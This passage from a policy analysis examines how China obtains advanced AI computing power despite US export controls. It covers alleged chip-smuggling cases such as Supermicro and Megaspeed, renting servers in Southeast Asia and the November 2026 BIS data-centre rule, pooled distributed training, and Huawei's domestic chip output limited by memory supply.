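The indictment calls the buyer Company-1, and press reports identify it as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Comparing its orders with its premises should have raised suspicion. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026), who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, points out that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. According to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to store or use so much equipment. Physical inspections also failed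 to expose the scheme, because the defendants allegedly deceived the inspectors.

BIS eventually put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to this buyer, long before the charges became public. Officials can therefore know about a large scheme for some time while it is missing from every public estimate. If similar investigations are under way now, the government has detected a larger share of smuggling than the public record shows.

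### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Epoch AI's table lists the missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald estimates that China has received only about 40,000 H200s under the licences that the United States began to allow in December 2025, which is fewer than the number of missing chips.

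Missing chips have not necessarily been smuggled, and Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". But Nvidia has not published how many it found at the additional sites. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

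If Nvidia is right, Megaspeed should be removed from Epoch AI's table, which would cut the table's total computing power by 39%. In the simplified calculation above, removing Megaspeed lowers the total at a 25% detection rate from 610,000 to about 430,000.

Another allegation, which came out after Epoch AI's estimate and is not included in it, suggests that the estimate could be too low. Two people who know a senior Megaspeed executive told the news site *The Information* that the executive had helped to arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies. These shipments reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all the cases in Epoch AI's table combined. It is unclear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's own. The claim rests on personal accounts, so it deserves much less weight than Sun's plea.

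Nvidia seems to have failed to vet Megaspeed properly, whether or not the chips went to China. The company used to be 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes a weekday visit in 2025 to Megaspeed's Singapore office, where reporters found two employees. Even so, Nvidia made Megaspeed one of its official cloud partners.

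The licence requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies even when they operate abroad, so Megaspeed's ownership matters as much as the location of its servers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found a network of owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is a Chinese company, Nvidia would have needed licences even for servers that never left Malaysia.

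### What Nvidia has said

For years, Huang insisted that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. When the *Financial Times* reported the sales of mid-2025, based on contracts and interviews, Nvidia again said that it had seen "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). The company added that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition". The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia knew about or took part in the sales.

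Nvidia does not service smuggled chips. Semafor's *Nvidia repair work reveals China smuggling* (2025) cites a Reuters report that about a dozen other companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips, with the government and the military among their customers. These repairs indicate that banned chips are in China.

Nvidia also says that it complies with the export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. If so, outsiders can learn very little from its failure to find evidence of smuggling. Its statement that it has located Megaspeed's chips is more useful, because investigators can check it against import records and serial numbers.

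In November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into Huang after he admitted to an affair with the Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. Grunewald also reports that Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed when Singapore authorities detained the executive. The Justice Department then took over the Megaspeed investigation. None of this shows that the chips went to China, but it is a reason not to rely on Nvidia's word in place of an independent count.

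### Smaller cases

Most other known cases are far smaller. Epoch AI's table includes 1,776 H100s linked to the company Hao Global, and a plea agreement indicates that these chips reached China. The table also includes about 10,000 chips linked to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore that was one of Nvidia's first official partners in the region. Aperia's chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the US Department of Justice alleges that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand.

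Prosecutors have brought further cases since Epoch AI published its estimate, including Taiwan's indictment of an Nvidia manager in August 2026 and the Earthmade indictment that October. The table does not include these two indictments.

Customs officers have caught some shipments in transit. Under pressure from the United States, Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to ship American AI chips. In June 2026 its officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that lacked a permit for re-export elsewhere in Asia (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026, value in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another interception that October. Both shipments had false customs declarations, so the permit rule worked only because officers checked more than the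 paperwork. Together, the two shipments were worth about 1% as much as the servers in the Supermicro case.

C4ADS searched public records for evidence of the trade. It identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, enough to buy about ten H100s at the manufacturer's price. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

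These quantities are tiny, but they come only from documents that name the chips. The documents also show, as the big cases do not, that small consignments have crossed several borders for years without customs officers stopping them.

Financial documents can expose buyers too. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

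### A scattered trade or a few hubs?

Two alleged cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table, or 89%. If all of Megaspeed's chips turn out to be in Southeast Asia, Supermicro alone accounts for more than 80% of the remaining total. On this evidence, chip smuggling resembles A.Q. Khan's nuclear network, in which many firms took part but most of the goods passed through one organisation. Shutting down a few hubs should then stop most of the smuggling.

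Analysts had expected large hubs might appear. An early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) described how smuggling might work, with a few front companies posing as cloud providers and buying in bulk from Nvidia or server makers. The CNAS model includes both such front companies and smaller shell companies that buy from resellers.

However, large cases may dominate the table only because they are easier to detect. An order worth billions of dollars leaves import records and involves many employees, and the chips use more electricity than the buyer can explain. Prosecutors and journalists also have more reason to spend a year investigating such an order than a suitcase of graphics cards.

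Suppose, for illustration, that investigators detect 80% of the computing power moved by very large operations but only 5% of what small ones move. The 252,000 H100-equivalents in the two big cases would then mean that large operations moved 315,000 in total. The other 30,000 known H100-equivalents would mean that small operations moved 600,000. Small operations would account for about two-thirds of the trade, even though the two big cases make up 89% of the known volume.

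The true difference in detection rates may well be smaller than that. Large smugglers can afford better concealment, and the alleged Supermicro scheme ran for about two years despite its size. But the example shows that the table is not enough to answer the question, because Epoch AI applies the same detection rate to large and small cases.

The Chinese end of the trade looks much more scattered, with dozens of sellers and many orders of a few hundred chips or fewer, but some sellers are very large. The *Financial Times* linked about $400 million of the $1 billion in sales it reported to a single company, Gate of the Era. The many retailers could also be buying from a few wholesalers. If most of the shops in Shenzhen get their stock from the same few diverted shipments, the authorities could cut off many of them by stopping one supplier, as with the ten brokers in the earlier example who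 all bought from one distributor.

Both kinds of trade probably exist, with a few large operations supplying most of the chips for big clusters and small traders supplying universities and minor companies. If a hub is closed, others may take its place. OBON and Megaspeed had nothing as hard to replace as an ASML machine, since their main assets were a company registration, money and a seller willing to believe them.

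Changes in China's chip supply after the Supermicro arrests would be better evidence of how concentrated the smuggling trade is than another count of cases. If two or three hubs carried most of the trade, restricted chips should have become noticeably scarcer and more expensive there during 2026, whereas prices should hardly have moved if the trade is scattered. Epoch AI expects that the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling. Any test would have to account for the newly licensed H200s, which could also lower demand for smuggled chips.

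## Can computing power be rented or pooled instead of imported?

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can pay somebody else to run them in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia. The company's engineers use the chips over the internet and download the finished model, so no controlled chip enters China. American law mostly allowed this until 19 November 2026.

A developer might also pool chips by training one model across many sites, each too small to train it alone. Chinese companies have already obtained a great deal of computing power by renting, but the models trained by pooling so far are much smaller than frontier models.

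### Why renting fell outside the rules

BIS has long treated shipping hardware or software abroad, or letting someone abroad download a program, as an export. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS saw no export when foreigners used software on an American company's server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 took a similar view of computing power, where the customer gets the result of a calculation and the machine does not move.

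After November 2023, a Chinese-owned company needed a licence to buy an H100 anywhere in the world, but it could rent the same chip from a Malaysian owner without one.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, tried to deal with rented computing power by controlling the export of model weights. A customer who trained an advanced model abroad might need a licence to move it. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider could in some cases be liable for aiding and abetting a violation, and should ask whether its customer meant to export the model.

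BIS also warned in 2025 that letting a customer train AI models on advanced chips could require a licence under its catch-all controls if the work might serve Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Ordinary commercial customers could keep renting.

### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

The largest known landlord is Megaspeed, which rented out tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

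Other cases are smaller. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, where it wanted to train a model on the data. In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought them for about $100 million, and its customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The chips are equivalent to roughly 5,800 H100s, at two and a half H100s per Blackwell chip. Such arrangements could be legal at the time.

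ChinaTalk estimates that all such arrangements provide about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. The larger estimate is probably no more reliable than the smuggling figures, because rental contracts are private and legal deals don't lead to indictments that can be counted. If it is even roughly right, though, more computing power escaped the chip controls through a gap in the rules than through smuggling.

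Renting chips exposes the tenant to a US cutoff that smuggling them would avoid. Rented chips remain under US jurisdiction, usually in a country that wants to buy more of them, so Washington can press their owner to cut the tenant off. It has no such power over a smuggled server in Shenzhen. A cutoff comes too late for models that the tenant has already trained and copied, but it stops the tenant from training the next one there.

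### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS applied the licence requirement to the chips, based on how the data centre will use them. It did not declare that renting computing power is an export.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in group D:5, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a Chinese company rents through a middleman. BIS reviews applications case by case.

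The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Johor first serves Malaysian banks and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster points out that this holds even if the owner or operator took no part in the original export. Exporters also lose the usual US exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts.

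Operators must add up the computing power that all their linked data centres provide to Chinese customers. Data centres are linked if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.

Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs each new generation of chips to stay in business, but weaker for a company set up to serve a single customer, because it can close when the contract ends.

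Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, both recommends videos and trains large language models, and the two jobs can run on the same chips. A cloud provider that rents out whole servers may not be able to see which job a customer is running.

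The rule doesn't seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. BIS describes the new restriction as one on exports to overseas data centres, and no chip is exported when a Chinese company rents from a data centre in Virginia. But American officials can inspect that data centre and question its owner much more easily than they could in Johor.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS itself, had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before.

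### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would fill 95 servers. Only about 300 of the newer B200s would reach the same threshold, since each has two and a half times the TPP of an H100.

This cluster is small by the standards of leading developers. The world's largest AI data centre already had about 130 times as much computing power in September 2024.

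A rough calculation shows what a tenant could train just under the threshold. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and training runs often achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the total operations used to train several well-known models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 come from their developers, and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI estimates.

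| Model | Training compute (operations) | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 4 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 2 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 4 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | about 7 years |

Without a licence, a tenant could train something like DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released in December 2024, but would need until the 2030s to match the training compute of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The threshold will allow better models over time as developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. If the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed level of ability, BIS will have to keep lowering the threshold, whereas in the 1990s the government kept raising its limit on computers.

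For now the threshold is low enough to cover most large-scale renting. To keep all of the million H100-equivalents cited by ChinaTalk without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unlinked data centres. The rule's effect will therefore depend mainly on how many licences BIS grants, which case-by-case review leaves to its discretion.

### Licences for five countries

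Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to non-American customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

Like a catch-all control, the data-centre control can fail if the customer lies to the exporter, in this case about its tenants. If a requirement covers a whole country, every large order from such customers goes to BIS before the chips leave, and officials can check, for example, whether the buyer has a building with enough power.

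Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. They still need a licence to supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The United States was reluctant to punish Turkey over Pakistan's nuclear purchases, and Singapore and Malaysia are valuable partners too, so there is some reason to doubt these threats. But restrictions on chips are easier to impose than a cut in military aid to an ally, and BIS has already imposed some on all five countries.

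### Objections to the rule

Data centre operators complain mostly about cost. In The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), a Thai industry source said data centres would need new staff and systems to find out who owns each customer, who finally uses the computing power and whether the customer passes it on. Operators that turn customers away may also be left with idle chips, and projects that counted on Chinese customers could face delays or redesign.

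The same source expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain, because their data centres in Thailand can get chips under the exemption while a Thai competitor waits for a licence. The source is anonymous and presumably has an interest in the matter, but the objection is hard to dismiss, because the rule sets different requirements for identical data centres depending on where their parent companies are based. BIS could argue that it has more power over American companies, though Supermicro is based in California and its servers were still allegedly diverted.

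Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres across Southeast Asia, with Malaysia among the worst affected. Park also reports a more cooperative response from the Malaysian government. Four days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips. The Thai government said it was reviewing the rule.

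The Thai source added that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may turn to Chinese-made chips. This familiar objection to using chokepoints may apply more strongly to renting than to smuggling, since a company that can lawfully rent the best American chips has little reason to use worse ones.

Lawyers have a different complaint, about data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about these centres' legal status "significant but contestable".

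BIS's earlier positions offer some support to both sides. Since 2023, chips "for" a company headquartered in China have needed a licence. If a Malaysian firm buys 5,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them for three years, one could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company. But the Malaysian firm could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. It could also cite *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), in which BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres in May that they did not have to stop using their chips. Within days, Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) noted that the guidance did not define "bona fide operators".

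Whether the older deals were lawful affects who could face penalties. If they were, the 90-day deadline gives landlords a fair chance to adjust. If not, some landlords may have to decide whether applying for a licence would mean admitting a violation.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct solution. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to what the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from another location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie takes this condition as a sign that the law might not affect every cloud service.

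Commerce could then regulate the rental itself, however the chips reached the data centre. The definition appears to cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule seems to leave out. A statute would also be harder to undo than a rule. BIS stopped applying the AI Diffusion Rule with an announcement, and a later administration could drop the new rule almost as easily.

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after a committee had approved it unanimously. The Senate received it the next day, and CongressDocket's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, showed no further action by June. According to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*, Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee.

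Supporters of the bill may have weakened BIS's legal position. Mike Lawler, its sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, agreed that the law did not explicitly cover remote access. A company that rents out computing power could cite both statements in its defense if accused of breaking the rules before November. The November rule is easier to defend because it regulates shipments and transfers of chips, which the existing law plainly covers.

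In June 2026 two House members, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step against loopholes that China had been using for years.

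### Why training needs fast links

A rented cluster is useful because its chips are close together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 72 billion weights in the simplest way. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. All the groups have to average their gradients before the next step so that the copies stay identical.

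At two bytes per number, each gradient is 144 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second, typical of a modern data centre, can transfer it in about three seconds. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second would take 3.2 hours. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take more than 36 years on the home connection.

Large models add a second difficulty. They do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across many chips, which have to exchange partial results within every step. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says developers prefer to concentrate their chips for this reason and because the same technicians can then look after all the hardware.

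The usual way to reduce the traffic is to communicate less often. In a method called local SGD, each copy of the model trains by itself for a number of steps before the copies average their weights. Averaging after every 500 steps, instead of after every one, cuts the 36 years of transfers to about four weeks.

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, refines this idea. After a stretch of independent training, each site sends the others the difference between its current weights and those it started from. The sites then average these differences and treat the result as if it were one large gradient. In the first experiments, on small models, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later versions send one part of the model at a time while training continues, or keep going when some hardware fails.

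Developers can also compress the updates they send. They transmit a rough version of each update, record what it left out, and add the missing part to the next one.

These savings have a drawback, because the copies diverge while they train separately. Averaging two of them can produce a model worse than either, just as the point halfway between two neighbouring valleys may be on a ridge. The risk grows with the number of copies and the time between exchanges, though it seems to affect larger models less.

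### How large a model has anyone trained this way?

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers in several countries. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights released in 2026, trained it on volunteers' hardware over ordinary internet connections. They compressed the updates exchanged during training 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections were no longer the main obstacle, at least at that size.

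Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the model's 72 billion weights required 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about seven times as many and GPT-5 nearly 140 times as many. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, so the gap is probably wider now.

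Rahman's May 2026 study finds that training becomes less efficient and more expensive as it is spread across more sites. Its figures come from a simulation that extrapolates beyond the largest real experiments, so they are better evidence for this trend than for the exact cost.

Leading developers also have reason to connect sites, because a single power grid may not be able to supply the next data centre. Sevilla and Troynikov concluded in 2025 that a developer could train one model across very large data centres linked by thousands of kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Such a project would differ from Covenant-72B in the size of its sites and in its dedicated cables, which the sites' owner would pay for.

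### Which controls does pooling weaken?

Pooling is mainly a problem for rules that depend on finding large clusters. A frontier data centre is too big to hide, because its buildings are visible in satellite images and its electricity use shows up on the grid. Some proposals for governing AI rely on this visibility and would require developers to register every cluster above a certain size. If developers could do the same work at many smaller sites, inspectors would find those sites much harder to detect.

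The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations used in training, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Splitting a training run among ten sites does not change the total, so the legal duties stay the same, but it could make it harder for regulators to discover a developer who ignores them.

Pooling weakens chip export controls much less, because it does not create any chips. A company that wants to match the computing power of 100,000 H100s must acquire at least that much, whether it uses one site or several, and more if the sites work together inefficiently. Companies inside China also have little need to hide their clusters, since American inspectors cannot enter their data centres. They can put all their chips in one building, which is the cheapest way to train.

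Pooling adds some value to chips that reach China in small lots, because better methods could make scattered chips a useful supplement to a large cluster. But the owners would have to agree to work together, and most bought the chips for their own purposes.

An international agreement to limit the training of very powerful models would be more vulnerable to rented or pooled computing power than export controls are. Inspectors would have to establish that no country was secretly training such a model, and governments that had signed would have a new reason to hide such training.

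## Can China make the chips itself?

China already makes AI chips, but far fewer than it would need to replace the ones it cannot buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. More than two-fifths of Huawei's output also depends on foreign memory, much of which comes from a stockpile that is running out.

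### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the circuits with specialised software, and a foundry builds the logic dies layer by layer on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines print each pattern with light, and other machines add material, etch it away, or fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. A packaging company then mounts the logic and memory on a base that connects them through thousands of tiny wires.

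| Input | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese suppliers | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | Huawei, Cambricon and others | No |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | None | Yes |
| Older lithography | ASML, Nikon | One, far behind | Nearly |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and others | Naura, AMEC and others | For some tools |
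| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and XMC, in small volumes | Yes, for now |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor and others | Several | Less so |

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's logic dies, has no extreme-ultraviolet machines. It uses older ones and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030.

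Spare parts are the easiest input to buy piecemeal. Chip factories constantly replace seals, valves and pumps, which many companies make. But the optics in ASML's machines come from a single German company, Zeiss, so a factory that can find every pump it needs may still have to stop because it can't get a lens.

### The client that ordered Huawei's dies

US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

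SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei has stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these dies, according to The Decoder, though it is unclear how many came through Sophgo. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies and has about 80% of an H100's computing power on paper. The stockpile would therefore be enough to make chips with the combined computing power of nearly 1.2 million H100s, well above Epoch AI's central estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

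This leak ran through the world's largest foundry and did not need dozens of brokers. The foundry had strong reasons to obey American law, but the leak was possible because foundries had largely relied on what customers told them about their designs.

### Guilty until proven small

BIS first sent TSMC an is-informed letter about advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies across the industry. They must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre or finer process falls under the strictest part of entry 3A090 and is meant for data centres. Unless they can rebut that presumption, they need a licence to ship the chip wherever 3A090 chips need one.

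JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains that the rule allowed three kinds of rebuttal. A designer whom BIS has approved or authorised can attest that the chip is below the performance limits. Without such a designer, the foundry can verify the chip itself, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list can confirm that it has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion (an H100 has 80 billion). A packager can estimate the number from the dies' size and manufacturing process, so this check relies much less on the designer's word.

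According to the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, the November 2026 rule removes the foundry and packager routes for any designer that is located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or the five newly restricted countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The newspaper says the rule is aimed at shell companies. Before the rule, a Chinese-funded firm in Southeast Asia could split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Such a firm now needs BIS's approval or a licence, but enforcing this depends on identifying who owns it.

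TSMC reacted within a day. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence, which leaves most Chinese designers with 28- or 40-nanometre processes. The rule also affects products that have little to do with AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for smartphones, televisions and cars among those at risk. Korean packaging firms are worried, since six of the 24 approved companies are Korean.

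Designers that want approved status have little time left. BIS extended the deadline for applications in April 2026, but only to 31 December.

### Memory bought in time

BIS did not control HBM until its rule of December 2024, more than two years after its first general controls on AI chips. In the meantime, Chinese companies built up more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks by Epoch AI's count, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix next to the TSMC dies.

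Fishman warned about this when he argued against tightening controls in small steps. HBM was already a chokepoint in 2022, when only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made it. A rule covering it then would have left much less time for hoarding.

### The long way round to SMIC

Chipmaking tools have also reached China through intermediaries, in one case the manufacturer's own subsidiary. Applied Materials, a Californian toolmaker, partly built ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, at a site in Massachusetts. It sent them to its Korean subsidiary for final assembly and testing, and then to SMIC, which the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List in December 2020. The Sunday Guardian reports 56 illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022, worth about $126 million.

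Applied Materials argued that the work in Korea had transformed the machines enough to free them from US controls. BIS rejected this defence, according to Hoodline (2026). In February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of about $252 million, its second-highest ever. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that this was the most the law allowed. Applied Materials also had to carry out two audits of its export compliance.

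A fine of twice the value of the goods should deter other large toolmakers, which have a lot to lose and, unlike shell companies, cannot disappear. But the case failed to keep the tools from the buyer. The penalty came three and a half years after the last shipments, and a chip factory can use an ion implanter for much longer than that.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

Huawei's output for 2026 divides up according to where the memory comes from.

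| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The units are Epoch AI's median estimates. The last column is a rough calculation that counts each 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the 880,000 to the 910C. By these estimates, the chips with Chinese HBM supply only about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia ships. The 950PR adds considerably more computing power, but its slow memory makes it suitable mainly for prefill, the stage when a model processes the user's input before it starts to answer.

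The 950 is newer than the 910C and yet weaker on paper, probably because Huawei designed it for SMIC's factories. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple model of yield, the share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's about 400. If 50% of SMIC's larger dies worked, about 66% of the smaller ones would work at the same defect rate. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get more than twice as many working dies from each wafer.

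SMIC does not publish its yields for these chips, so the 50% figure is an assumption. It is not outlandish, since 3DTested describes a scenario in which fewer than half of SMIC's Ascend dies work.

### Is memory really the limit?

SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and will reach 80,000 in 2027. It thinks Huawei needs at most 20,000 a month. Over a year, that many wafers would be enough for 8.6 million Ascend 950s, or about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, assuming about 143 dies per wafer, a 50% yield and two dies per chip.

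That is nearly five times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make, and the main reason for the difference is memory. As in the earlier model of supply networks, a buyer with plenty of one part is still held back by the scarcest. (Even 4.3 million would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's output.)

Other estimates of Huawei's production have been much lower. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now puts the figure at 800,000. The stockpiled TSMC dies may explain part of the gap, because they count toward Huawei's shipments but not toward what China can manufacture.

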